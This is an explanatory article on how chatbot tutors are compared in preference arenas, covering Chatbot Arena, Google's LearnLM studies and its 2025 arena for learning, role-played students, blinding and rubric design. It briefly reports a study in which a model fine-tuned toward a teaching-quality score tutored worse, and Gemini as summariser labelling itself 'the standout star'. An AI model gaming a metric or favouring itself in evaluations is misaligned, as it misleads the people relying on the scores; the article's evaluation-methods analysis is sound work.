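# Expert preference arenas for chatbots: role-played learners, separate reviewers and pairwise judgement

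## What a preference arena is and why tutoring needed a different one

A preference arena ranks chatbots by combining many people's choices between them. Each person reads what two systems wrote, without knowing which system wrote what, and says which they prefer. The best-known example is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and lets any visitor vote. In 2025 Google ran another kind, an "arena for learning", in which educators played students in conversations with chatbots, and then educators and other teaching experts compared the transcripts. The two kinds produce similar-looking rankings but use quite different methods, mainly because tutoring is a long conversation that the tutor is supposed to lead.

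### Why people do the judging

Some tests of a language model, such as multiple-choice questions, need no human judge because a program can check the answers against a key. Tutoring queries can have more than one good response. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's tutoring models with queries such as how to find the roots of x² + 2x = 0. Suppose tutor A factorises the equation into x(x + 2) = 0 and gives both roots, 0 and −2, while tutor B asks the student what the two terms on the left have in common. Neither has made a mistake, but a program checking for "0 and −2" would mark tutor B wrong, even though many teachers would want a tutor to respond that way.

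Researchers have tried to get round this by scoring how closely a reply matches a model answer. Jurenka and colleagues point out that a learner's question has many equally good replies rather than one model answer, and that a system that always replies "Hello" can do well on some of these scores. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on ordinary chat in which several common match scores agreed only very weakly with human judgement. Fixed sets of questions can also leak into the data that developers train on, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give as a reason for building a live site in *Chatbot Arena*. Jurenka and colleagues used a language model for narrow checks, such as whether a tutor had revealed the answer, but still treated human judgement as the standard.

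### Who talks, who judges, and in what form

First, someone has to hold a conversation with the model. Real students with real homework give the most believable data, but they are hard to recruit, and Jurenka and colleagues add that it is hard to justify trying out a possibly poor tutor on them. The usual substitute is a *role-player*, a person who talks to the model while acting as someone else. In the example, a maths teacher might play an impatient fifteen-year-old who divides both sides by x and so loses the root 0. Role-players are available and have agreed to be test subjects for pay, but they may not behave like students, and Jurenka and colleagues themselves describe the validity of role-play as questionable.

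Either the role-player or a *reviewer*, who reads transcripts of other people's conversations, then judges the tutoring. The judge's background also matters. Learners know what they found helpful but cannot always tell whether the teaching was sound or the mathematics correct. Educators can, but they are more expensive to recruit. Organisers normally practise *blinding*, which means not telling participants which model produced which conversation, so that a company's reputation does not raise its tutor's ratings.

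The last choice is the form of the judgement. With a *rating scale*, the judge scores one reply or conversation at a time, say from 1 to 5 for overall quality. With a *rubric*, the judge scores several qualities separately, each on its own scale. Tutor A might get 5 for accuracy and 1 for not giving answers away too quickly, while tutor B gets 5 for both. With a *pairwise preference*, the judge compares A and B and says which is better, sometimes with the option of declaring a tie or saying how much better. All three methods can apply to a single message or a whole conversation.

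Smith and colleagues tried five of these combinations on general-purpose chatbots and found that none was best for everything. They used paid online workers and conversations with six messages from each side. Pairwise comparison of whole conversations tended to work best when the difference between two models emerged only after several turns. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted the conversation so far better than the other's. Rating one model at a time worked well for models of the same type that differed slightly in quality. Tutoring seems to suit comparison of whole conversations, although the chatbots in that experiment were making small talk.

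### How a crowd arena works

Arena makes these choices in the way that takes the least effort to run. The same visitor talks to the chatbots and judges them, and the verdict is a pairwise preference. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over scores because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one marking standard.

A visitor types any prompt. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can vote at once or keep chatting with both models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied a period when there were four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The last is closer to a rating than to a preference, and voters used it like one. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they pressed it more and more often for the same unchanged pairs of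 models, while in 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a side.

The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once people know the names do not count towards the ranking. In the early data, Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, since a chatbot that gives its name undoes the blinding. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, describes much the same routine, in which the same two models keep answering follow-up messages until the visitor votes, and then the site draws new ones. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the accumulated votes into one score per system, and the leaderboard lists the systems by score.

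The method scales well. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes on 50 models from some 90,000 users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the rankings, put the total number of votes at over 3 million about a year later. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

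### The trouble with identical inputs

Sending both models the same message is good experimental practice as long as there is only one message, because then only the models differ. Most crowd votes have been of this kind. Conversations in the early Arena data averaged 1.3 turns, so at least about two thirds of them ended after a single exchange.

The student in the quadratic example has one text box, so their second message goes to both tutors. Tutor A has solved the problem, while tutor B has asked what the two terms have in common. If the student types "they both have an x", tutor B can continue its lesson, but tutor A receives an irrelevant remark about an equation it has already solved. If the student types "thanks, can I have another one?", the message suits tutor A but ends tutor B's lesson before it begins. One tutor must always continue from a reply to something the other wrote. Five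 turns later, at least one of the two transcripts is not a lesson that its tutor led.

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), Google's account of its 2025 arena, argues that existing arenas could not compare tutors because they gave both models identical inputs on every turn, which hid how each model would guide a student through a full session by itself. This matters because leading the student is a large part of tutoring. Jurenka and colleagues cite evidence that human tutors ask more questions in a session than their students do, whereas developers have mostly trained chatbots to settle a query in one reply. A vote after the first exchange probably favours a chatbot that does this, because it has already given a complete answer when a tutor that leads the student has only asked a question.

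Two other ways of feeding a conversation to a model have related problems. In the turn-by-turn method that Smith and colleagues tested, the person picks the better of two replies, and that reply becomes part of a single shared conversation. The person's messages now always make sense, but the history mixes replies from both tutors, so tutor B may have to follow up an explanation that tutor A gave. Researchers can also script the user's messages in advance, as in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). This makes the inputs repeatable, but the messages can't respond to what the model says. In one kind of exchange that the study flagged as jarring, the model responds to warning signs in the first message by declining to help plan a trip, and the user later asks for help planning the trip again. A script can work with a chatbot that mostly answers questions,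 but it would quickly fail with a tutor that mostly asks them, because the scripted messages wouldn't answer the tutor's questions.

The remaining option is to have one person hold two separate conversations on the same task, one with each model, and to compare them afterwards. Such a pair is called a *match-up*. Each tutor now gets replies to its own questions, but the inputs no longer match. The role-player may be more patient the second time, or may have learned the common-factor trick from the first tutor, and a reviewer cannot easily separate these effects from the quality of the teaching.

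### How Google's team got there

LearnLM is Google's programme for adapting its Gemini models to teaching. Its May 2024 report, by Jurenka and colleagues, evaluated LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Gemini 1.0 with extra training on tutoring dialogues. The report compared it with ordinary Gemini 1.0 given a published tutoring prompt. The team was unsure which kind of human evaluation to trust and tried several.

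| Evaluation | Who talked to the tutor | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner questionnaire | Paid learners, in open 45-minute sessions on an educational video | The same learners | The session, on seven questions |
| Turn ratings | The same learners | Experts in teaching | Each tutor message, on nine teaching moves |
| Conversation ratings | Graduate-level experts role-playing learners | Experts in teaching | Each whole conversation, on a 27-item rubric with five-point scales |
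| Side-by-side comparison | The same role-players | The same experts | Both conversations together, on five questions with seven-point answers |

The open sessions were the most natural but also the most wasteful. The team collected 179 conversations and kept 102, after discarding those that the experts flagged as poor and those with fewer than ten turns. The remaining data showed a difference between the two tutors on only one of the seven questions. Learners who had worked with LearnLM-Tutor felt more confident about applying what they had learnt on their own.

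The turn ratings had a different weakness. For each message, the experts decided whether a given teaching move was called for, and then whether the tutor had made it. They agreed fairly well on whether a message explained a concept clearly. But their agreement was close to chance on whether the tutor had identified the student's goal or was monitoring the student's motivation (a Krippendorff's alpha of about zero, where 1 is perfect agreement). Those things may not be visible in a single message. Jurenka and colleagues had already noted that single turns are easier to judge but don't show some qualities.

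For the whole-conversation work, the team gave each role-player a *scenario*, a written brief with a persona, a goal, an opening message and actions to take, such as asking for a quiz. Each person played the same scenario with both tutors, one after the other. Reviewers scored each conversation on the rubric and then compared the two directly, and they could switch between the full transcripts. In the direct comparison, they preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of the five questions and had no preference on the fifth, accuracy.

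By December 2024 the team had settled on this last format. *LearnLM* (2024), its second report, explains that conversations without a scenario tend to meander, which makes them a poor basis for comparison. The team wrote 49 scenarios, sent the opening message automatically, and required at least ten turns. It randomised the order of the two models and collected 2,360 conversations, then asked a separate pool of experts to review the transcripts, with about three reviewers for each pair. Reviewers preferred the new LearnLM model to GPT-4o by an average strength of 31 per cent, to the Gemini 1.5 Pro it was built on by 13 per cent, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11 per cent. These figures average how strongly reviewers leaned on a seven-point scale, so they are not shares of match-ups won. Developers have since replaced every model in that comparison several times, but the 2025 arena kept the procedure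 and extended it.

A result from such a procedure raises three questions. The first is whether the conversation is realistic, since the fifteen-year-old who divides by x is played by a teacher who knows why that is wrong. The second is whether the judgement is reliable, since three other reviewers might have preferred the other tutor. The third is whether the procedure measures what matters. A reviewer can see in the transcript that tutor B got the student to find the common factor, but finding out whether a student can solve x² + 5x = 0 the following week requires real students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a later study in UK classrooms, tested LearnLM with real students in a randomised trial.

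## How the two-stage arena for learning was run

Google's LearnLM team tested five models between 7 and 17 May 2025 and published the results later that month in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*. The models were Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o. GPT-4o here means a fixed version from August 2024 that OpenAI offered to developers, while ChatGPT-4o means whichever version OpenAI was running in its ChatGPT app at the time.

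The study kept the two stages of its 2024 predecessor, with role-players in the first and a separate pool of reviewers in the second. The team split the work because acting as a student can conflict with judging a tutor. For example, a teacher playing the impatient fifteen-year-old with a quadratic to solve has to be pleased when tutor A hands over the answer, but to judge the tutoring she has to ask whether a real fifteen-year-old would have learnt anything. One role-player in the arena admitted to preferring a tutor only because it had let them change the subject. Reviewers avoid this conflict because they have no part to play and see only what happened.

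### Holding the conversations

The team based its 49 scenarios on suggestions from teachers and partner organisations and on common uses that Google's product staff had identified. Some scenarios came with learning material, such as a video or a homework problem.

Each scenario also contained *system instructions*, directions that a school or software company gives a model before the student types anything. For the quadratic, they might tell the tutor to offer hints, keep its messages short and never state the roots. The team had published some examples with *LearnLM*, its December 2024 report. In one, a programming teacher threatens to fire the tutor if it writes long answers or gives too much help. In another, the tutor must make a plan, guide the student through it, and wrap up once the student has shown some understanding.

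The 189 educators in the first stage held 2,666 conversations, which made 1,333 match-ups, or about seven per person. The two models appeared in random order and received the same system instructions and learning material.

Everyone typed into the same web interface, which the team had built for blind comparisons. It hid the models' names and the reasoning that some models write out before replying. The team did not tell participants which models were in the arena. The team also left out the study modes that some companies had added to their apps, because it wanted to compare the models themselves.

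Every model used the same interface, but it did not affect them all equally. The interface could display headings and bullet points but not LaTeX, the code that models often use to write mathematics. If a tutor wrote one half in LaTeX, the student could see "\frac{1}{2}". Participants complained about this with several models, including Gemini. Chat apps usually turn such code into readable formulas, so a model that relied on it heavily probably looked worse in the arena than it would have in its own app.

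### Reviewing the transcripts

In the second stage, 206 experts made 4,306 assessments, or about 3.2 per match-up and 21 per reviewer. The reviewers saw the two transcripts from each match-up in random order, without the models' names. They read and rated the conversations one at a time, then compared them directly.

Reviewers used a 25-item rubric. Each item was a statement about the tutor, which they rated on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could also mark an item as not applicable, but then had to explain why. The items fell under five principles of teaching. One concerns cognitive load, which is how much a student has to hold in mind at once, and another concerns metacognition, which is a student's awareness of their own thinking.

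| Principle | Number of items | An example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Manages cognitive load | 9 | Messages are the right length for this student |
| Inspires active learning | 4 | The tutor does not give answers away too quickly |
| Deepens metacognition | 4 | The tutor leads students to find their own mistakes |
| Stimulates curiosity | 3 | The tutor responds well if the student gets frustrated |
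| Adapts to the learner | 5 | The tutor does not hold back information to no purpose |

The list is almost the same as the 29-item rubric in *LearnLM*, but omits four general items. One of those asked whether the tutor had made any factual mistakes, so the 2025 rubric, surprisingly, has nothing on accuracy. Reviewers still noticed errors and could take them into account when they compared the conversations. One reviewer complained that a tutor had told the student that two wrong answers were right.

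Because the order was fixed, reviewers had gone through the same 25 statements twice by the time they decided which tutor was better. This probably made them read carefully, and it gave people from different subjects a shared idea of good tutoring. But it also means their direct preferences were not a fully independent check on the rubric, because they had just learned from it what to look for.

### Which tutor the reviewers preferred

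One question in the direct comparison asked reviewers which tutor "demonstrated better tutoring", and the team used the answers to rank the models on teaching quality. The percentages below, from *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, exclude ties.

| Rival | Preferences that went to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8% |
| o3 | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% |

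Gemini beat every rival, but by very different margins. When reviewers had a preference, they chose ChatGPT-4o over Gemini about four times in ten, and GPT-4o over Gemini less than twice in ten. The team did not say how many ties it had left out. If a third of the assessments comparing Gemini with ChatGPT-4o were ties, for example, only about 41 per cent of the total favoured Gemini.

The report's abstract gives an overall figure of 73.2 per cent, while the plain average of this table is 72.1 per cent. The abstract's figure seems to come from a different question, which asked which tutor better helped the student reach their learning goal.

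Gemini also had the highest rubric score on all five principles, with 84.4 per cent for active learning and between 82.0 and 82.9 per cent for the others. These percentages are average levels of agreement, not exam marks or shares of satisfied reviewers. The team coded the seven possible answers from −3 for "strongly disagree" to +3 for "strongly agree" and then converted the averages to percentages. It gave no formula, but the natural one is to add 3 and divide by 6, which turns −3 into 0 per cent, a neutral answer into 50 per cent and +3 into 100 per cent. The team equates Gemini's 82.1 per cent for managing cognitive load with +2.0, whereas this formula gives +1.93, so it may have rounded loosely or used a slightly different method. Either way, the average answer was about one step below "strongly agree".

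The written comments help explain the preferences. Reviewers often complained that the other models solved the problem or wrote the essay for the student, sent too much text at once, or followed the student off topic. They liked Gemini because it kept asking questions and brought the student back to the task. A few found it cold or repetitive, and one described it sending long replies to a beginner who was already confused.

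The team also ran three narrower tests that did not depend on preferences between two tutors. In the first, the models rewrote 20 articles for different school grades, with 12 versions of each. Gemini missed the target reading level by 0.99 grades on average, and ChatGPT-4o, the next best, by 1.74. In the second, the models marked 2,000 written answers from schools in Ghana. Gemini and ChatGPT-4o both agreed with the experts' marks 84.1 per cent of the time, and o3 was less than a percentage point behind. The third, from Khan Academy, measured how well models could tell correct work from mistakes in maths conversations. Gemini scored 87.4 per cent and Claude 85.8, though Claude did slightly better when the student's answer was wrong.

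The gaps in the last two tests are much smaller than those in the arena. For instance, Claude was nearly as good as Gemini at spotting mistakes, yet lost about seven in ten comparisons. Gemini's lead therefore probably came mostly from how it conducted a lesson, and less from a better understanding of students' work.

### No later run

All five models are now long out of date, so the 2025 percentages are no guide to which chatbot a student should use today. *StudentBench*, a September 2026 comparison of AI and human tutors, tested 13 AI tutors, including two versions of Claude Opus 4.8, and lists several models that were too new to include, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

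Google does not seem to have run the arena again. In September 2026, its LearnLM web page still cited the Gemini 2.5 result and listed no newer arena, although it had added evidence from classroom trials. *StudentBench* is probably the closest successor, but there real students received the tutoring and the experts compared lesson plans.

Cost may be one reason. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* names the expense of expert judgement as a main limitation, although the team expected such arenas to remain useful for comparing models quickly. The study recruited nearly 400 people over two stages. Its newest model had been released the day before testing began, but any ranking that takes this much work will soon be out of date.

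The team also acknowledged that its scenarios covered only some of the ways people learn, and that each conversation was a single session, whereas real learning takes weeks or months. It left open whether the tutoring that experts liked would improve students' results.

### Google as organiser and competitor

Google designed the arena and also announced that its own model had won. Three days after testing ended, Ben Gomes, Google's chief technologist for learning, cited the arena as evidence that Gemini 2.5 was "the world's leading model for learning" (Gomes, 2025, *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini*). The research team had been slightly more careful and had written "a leading model for learning".

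The most important design choice was probably what to test. *LearnLM* explains that the team had decided nobody could write one definition of good tutoring for every age, subject and culture, so they trained their model to follow whatever teaching instructions a school or developer supplied. They first trained it on example conversations, each beginning with system instructions that described the teaching in it. They then asked people to judge how well different replies followed such instructions, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used its scores to train the tutor further. Google built the results into Gemini 2.5 before the arena.

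Every model received system instructions about teaching. Google's team wrote these instructions, the scenarios and the rubric, and in 2024 it had checked its draft scenarios against its own teaching principles. It had probably also been testing its models on some of the same scenarios for months. The 2024 and 2025 studies both used 49 scenarios, and one 2025 comment about a tutor forgetting *Hamlet* fits a scenario from the 2024 report. There is no sign that Google trained its models on the scenarios, but it knew what kind of test to expect, and the other companies presumably did not.

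There are good answers to much of this. Schools and education companies had told Google that they most wanted a model that would follow a teacher's instructions even when a student tried to get round them. The rival models received the same instructions in ordinary English, and a capable model should not need special training to understand "don't give away the answer". Google developed the rubric with outside teaching specialists and published every item, so anyone can check it for bias. It favours tutors that ask questions, but it also penalises tutors that hold back information for no good reason. Educators from outside the company chose between the tutors.

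I think the fairest reading is that Gemini was the best of the five at tutoring when someone had told it how to tutor.

 Many students open a chatbot without any such instructions, and the arena did not test how the models would treat them.

Training a model towards a known standard can also improve its scores more than its teaching. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a freely available model, to do better on a measure of teaching quality, and the model's tutoring got worse. The paper chose its cases by auditing a later Gemini model but did not retrain Gemini, so the result is a warning about the method and doesn't show that Gemini's lead in 2025 overstated how well it taught. Reviewers in the arena also read whole conversations, which are harder to game than a single automatic score.

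Google chose the versions and settings as well. Gemini's largest win was over GPT-4o, which was nine months old and the one model the team listed as an exception to its rule of using the latest versions. Gemini's result against ChatGPT-4o, a more current model, was much closer. The team also limited Claude's reasoning before each reply to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) so that conversations would not become too slow, but left Gemini and o3 on their default settings. It is unclear whether more reasoning would have made Claude a better tutor, but a neutral organiser might have asked Anthropic which setting to use.

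Finally, Google used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the participants' comments. The team replaced the models' names with letters and told Gemini not to be "overly even-handed". The summary called Model C, which was Gemini, "the standout star". This apparent bias had no effect on the win rates or the rubric scores, which came from people, and the summary also gave plenty of space to complaints about Model C. The team's use of Gemini in the Khan Academy test is more concerning, because there Gemini replaced an OpenAI model as the judge of whether each tutor had spotted the mistake. Gemini led Claude by only 1.6 points in that test, and a different judge might have changed that lead.

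### Did every match-up include Gemini?

The team could have tested all ten pairs that five models can form, or used a *common-opponent design*, in which one model appears in every match-up and the others are never compared with each other. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* does not say which the team did, but the numbers are strong evidence for the common-opponent design.

The team reports that an average of 6.8 educators played each pairing in each scenario. This fits a design in which Gemini met each of its four rivals in all 49 scenarios, because 1,333 match-ups divided by 196 combinations (4 × 49) is 6.8. If all ten pairs had been played, there would have been 490 combinations and an average of only 2.7 educators for each.

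Other details don't prove this, but they would be hard to explain otherwise. In the team's December 2024 study, every pair included Google's model. In the 2025 report, whenever a participant's comment makes both tutors identifiable, one of them is Gemini. Gemini's summary of the role-players' comments also numbers many of them. The quoted comments about ChatGPT-4o run from 0 to 128, those about Claude from 139 to 265, those about GPT-4o from 533 to 747, and those about o3 from 756 to 903, while comments about Gemini appear in all four ranges. A list sorted by Gemini's opponent would have this pattern.

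If the inference is right, the design made sense for Google, which mainly wanted to know how Gemini compared with its rivals. Each rival faced Gemini in about 333 match-ups, whereas spreading the same total over all ten pairs would have given about 133 per pair. The design also meant that no one compared Claude with o3, or either of them with ChatGPT-4o, so their places in the ranking depend entirely on how each did against Gemini.

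### How well the blinding worked

The team hid the models' names, but a participant can sometimes recognise a model anyway. The clearest clue in the first stage was speed. Role-players often complained that Model C was slow. One reported waiting ten minutes for a reply, and another described pauses of four or five minutes between messages. The team wrote that it had seen no delays with any of the "external" models. That is consistent with the complaints, because Gemini was not external and Google was running it on its own experimental equipment.

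The delays probably hurt Gemini on balance. At least one role-player preferred ChatGPT-4o because Gemini had lagged. Reviewers read finished transcripts, so the delays could not have affected them directly. They may have affected them indirectly, because a role-player who has waited ten minutes for a hint may write shorter and less patient replies, which the reviewer then reads.

Even in a transcript, writing style is a clue to which model wrote the replies. ChatGPT-4o used so many emojis that one role-player called it an "emoji storm", and reviewers mentioned them too. Models also differ in how much they write, even with the same instructions. *LearnLM* found that in the 2024 study, Google's tutor averaged 174 words per message and GPT-4o averaged 137.

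A common-opponent design makes it easier for reviewers to recognise a model. The average reviewer judged 21 match-ups, and if Gemini was in all of them, its style recurred while the other tutor's changed. Even without knowing it was Gemini, a reviewer who had liked the familiar tutor in the first few match-ups might have judged it more leniently in later ones. Random order prevents a model from gaining by always coming first, but it does not prevent this bias.

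The team could have measured the problem by asking participants whether they recognised either tutor and which company they thought had made it, but it reports no such question. Gemini's share of reviewers' preferences ranged from 61 to 82 per cent depending on its opponent, which suggests that reviewers were not simply rewarding a familiar style. A bias of a few points in each pairing could still easily have gone unnoticed.

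## Educators acting as learners

Educators played the students in Google's arena, so none of them needed the lesson. A tutor that does well with a pretend fifteen-year-old may do badly with a real one, so the reviewers' preferences depend on how well the educators acted.

People usually bring their own goals, knowledge and moods to a chatbot, but in role-play these come from the scenario. In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) define a role as a set of social expectations about how a person will behave and how others will respond. Chatbots also respond to roles. The researchers had a language model rewrite 5,107 questions from an online forum for people recovering from opioid addiction, wording each one as a patient, a carer or a health professional might ask it. Five chatbots gave the patients and carers more supportive answers than they gave the professionals, but those answers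 scored 19 per cent lower for knowledge. Similarly, if a maths teacher playing a struggling student writes "common factor" in her second message, the chatbot may pitch the lesson too high.

### Other ways to fill the student's seat

A real learner has a gap in their knowledge and usually a reason to close it, such as a test on Friday. If the lesson works, they learn something new, which makes them hard to use in a pairwise comparison because they can't take the same lesson from a second tutor as if the first had never happened.

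Visitors to a crowd arena ask questions they really want answered, but they may not be trying to learn. Someone who pastes in a quadratic might be a student, a parent checking homework or an engineer who just wants the roots. The site doesn't identify which, so later readers of the transcript can't tell whether the visitor got the help they wanted.

The student can also be a *simulated user*, a second language model instructed to behave like a student. It costs little and can repeat a lesson as often as the researchers like, but it may behave quite unlike a person.

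Role-play lets the organisers set the student's goal and repeat the same case, while a person still writes the messages to the chatbot. But the organisers have to invent the student.

### Writing the student

*LearnLM* built a template with guiding questions from the uses and problems that schools, companies and Google's product groups had described. Several team members, including two with years of experience in teaching and teacher training, then drafted scenarios independently. The whole team checked the drafts for errors and for gaps in the range of subjects, goals and personas.

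The template has nine parts. One of the published scenarios, about algebra, fills them in as follows.

| Part of the template | What the writer could enter | The algebra scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Subject area | One of eight subjects | Mathematics |
| Subtopic | Any topic within the subject | Algebra |
| Setting | Classroom or self-taught | Self-taught |
| Learning goal | Learn something new, get homework help, prepare for a test, or practise | Practise |
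| Learning material | A video, image or file, or nothing | Nothing |
| Persona | Three to six traits | Follows the tutor's lead, answers carefully, shows working when asked, asks superficial questions, wants to remember the topic |
| Opening message | A realistic first question | Add and multiply two polynomials |
| Conversation plan | Background and things to do | A nervous student with limited English is practising before a teacher calls on them in class |
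| System instructions | Directions for the tutor | Ask guiding questions, give hints, don't solve the problem |

The setting affects what counts as good tutoring. In a classroom scenario, the tutor should follow its system instructions even if the student objects, because they come from the teacher or school. In a self-taught scenario, it has some freedom to do what the student asks instead. So a tutor that refuses when a student writes "just tell me" may be right in a classroom scenario but too rigid in a self-taught one.

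The personas seem to vary less than the topics. *LearnLM* prints six scenarios in full, including two from a side study in medicine, but they use only four different personas. A student with faulty Python code and a medical student revising blood platelets have the same six traits, word for word. The team probably wrote a small set of learner types and reused them, so the 49 scenarios may cover far fewer than 49 kinds of student.

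### Acting the algebra scenario

The opening message gives two polynomials, P(x) = 2x³ − 5x² + 3x − 1 and Q(x) = x² + 4x − 2, and asks for their sum and product. A tutor that follows its instructions might ask which terms in P and Q can be combined. The role-player then has to answer as a nervous student would, in simple English.

The correct sum is 2x³ − 4x² + 7x − 3. The conversation plan asks the role-player to see whether the tutor is encouraging, "especially when you make mistakes", but doesn't say which mistakes to make. Suppose the role-player adds −5x² and x² and gets −6x² instead of −4x², and the tutor gives a hint about the signs. The role-player then has to decide whether the student understands the hint, partly understands it, or makes the same mistake on the next line.

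This decision largely determines how well the tutor appears to teach. A real student who gets −6x² may believe that a minus sign applies to everything after it, and may still believe it after several good hints. A role-player doesn't hold that belief, so the mistake can disappear as soon as the tutor says something sensible. A reviewer reading the transcript would think the hint had worked, when the teacher playing the student had decided that it should.

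The plan also requires the role-player to be both student and tester. While playing a nervous student, they have to check whether the tutor notices the nerves, which nervous students don't usually do.

### Collecting the conversations

The role-players in the December 2024 study had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. Each session began with a short training course on how to act the scenarios and a quiz that they had to pass. They then chose a scenario.

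Both tutors started from the same automatic opening message, and the ten-turn minimum, five from each side, stopped role-players from ending a lesson after one good answer. Most went well beyond this, and the four models averaged between 9.7 and 11.0 messages per conversation. The same person played the student in both conversations. Otherwise, if an easy-going teacher had played the student for tutor A and an abrupt one for tutor B, tutor A might have looked better only because its student was more cooperative.

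People who choose their own scenarios may pick topics they know well, and those are probably the hardest topics in which to act like a beginner.

The report gives inconsistent participant counts. Its overview lists 186 role-players and 248 reviewers, while the detailed description lists 168 and 228. One of the role-player figures is probably a typing error, since 186 and 168 contain the same digits in a different order. The difference hardly matters for the results, because the average role-player held about 13 or 14 conversations either way.

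### What the fidelity check measured

Before scoring a tutor, reviewers used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with the statement "The student followed the instructions of their 'learner persona'." The team averaged the ratings for each transcript, and by this measure role-players followed their instructions in 93.2 per cent of transcripts. If reviewers read all 2,360 conversations, role-players did not follow their instructions in about 160. *LearnLM* does not mention removing any of these.

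The check was worth doing, because a role-player who ignores the brief spoils the comparison. But it measured how well role-players followed the brief, not how closely they resembled real students. For example, the algebra persona asks superficial questions, so a role-player who asks two has followed the brief even if no student would have asked them. A more realistic performance might even have scored lower, since real students are inconsistent and a quiet one will sometimes ask a deep question.

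Asking the reviewers directly about realism would have helped only a little, because they were experienced tutors like the role-players and presumably had similar ideas about how students behave. If those ideas were wrong, the reviewers would not have noticed.

### Are teachers good stand-ins?

The argument for using experts is that their role-play should produce realistic conversations that are easy to compare and harm nobody. Teachers have met many learners, so they know how to imitate them. They can also act the same case twice, which a real learner cannot, and no child has to be taught by an untested tutor. *LearnLM* makes a more modest claim, calling its experts "imperfect proxies for students".

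Teachers have met many learners, but mostly in rooms where a teacher was present, and a student alone with a chatbot may behave differently. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* itself suggests why. Socratic questioning, in which the tutor gets the student to do most of the reasoning, depends partly on the student's trust in and respect for the teacher. The team argues that students see their relationship with an AI as more transactional, so they may be less willing to struggle and more likely to look for a shortcut. If so, a real fifteen-year-old might give up at the tutor's fourth question, while a teacher playing the student, who believes in the method, would patiently answer it. That would favor tutors that ask many questions, and reviewers praised the arena's winner for asking them.

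People who know a subject well also tend to misjudge what beginners find hard, which education researchers call the *expert blind spot*. Role-players who are told to be confused have to guess what would confuse a learner and for how long. In the Python scenario, the brief describes a student who has no idea why their program miscounts letters, but it also explains that the code overlooks capital vowels and treats punctuation marks as letters. The role-player then has to look for a mistake they have just read about. Neither of the LearnLM team's two arena-style studies measured how much this kind of knowledge changed the conversations.

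The blind spot should matter less when the role-player is a beginner too. In the 2025 arena, a participant whose subject was English played a teenager learning about AI. The participant complained that o3 had been confusing, adding "I was struggling and I am an adult", but reported knowing more about AI after the lesson with Gemini. Both the confusion and the learning were at least partly real. Organisers could make this more common by giving role-players topics outside their own field, although the role-players would then be worse at spotting a tutor's factual errors.

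Being able to act the same case twice is an advantage of role-play, but it has little to do with teaching experience, so other adults could do it as well.

Protecting children is a good reason to test new tutors on adults first, but the adults don't have to be teachers. In the medical side study, the team had 18 medical students act as learners, half in the early, classroom part of their training and half in the clinical part. They held 290 conversations across 50 scenarios. Although the students were really learning medicine and some of the topics may have been new to them, the brief for a lesson on jaundice in newborn babies required them to get a quiz question wrong on purpose.

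Finally, role-players have nothing at stake. They have no upcoming test, and they are paid to stay. A bored student can close the window, but the ten-turn minimum kept role-players from leaving early. When the team discarded the shortest conversations from its May 2024 study of paid learners, it probably removed some people who had lost interest.

Role-players may also overdo bad behaviour. One published persona, for a high-school student reading *Hamlet*, asks several unrelated questions, steers the talk away from schoolwork and argues with the tutor. Some students are like this, but a teacher who has to show all of it in ten or so messages may produce a more disruptive student than most tutors would ever meet. The team did not measure this either. It could affect the ranking by favouring tutors that are good at bringing students back to the task. In a sample of role-players' explanations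 from 2024, 21 per cent of those who preferred Google's model mentioned staying on topic, against 10 per cent of those who preferred a rival.

### When the actors are not experts

A medical study provides some evidence on how much the choice of actor matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to act out medical scenarios at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache during a night at the cinema. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants then listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

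The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. The gap is striking, but the models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

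Part of the problem was that people left out necessary information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of it, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes, and people often ignored correct suggestions. A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, about twice as often as in people's final answers.

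The participants were acting, so the study does not compare them with people who were actually ill. Bean and colleagues note that their scenarios lacked the urgency and stress of a real emergency. One participant seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the chatbot, as a role-player in the arena might.

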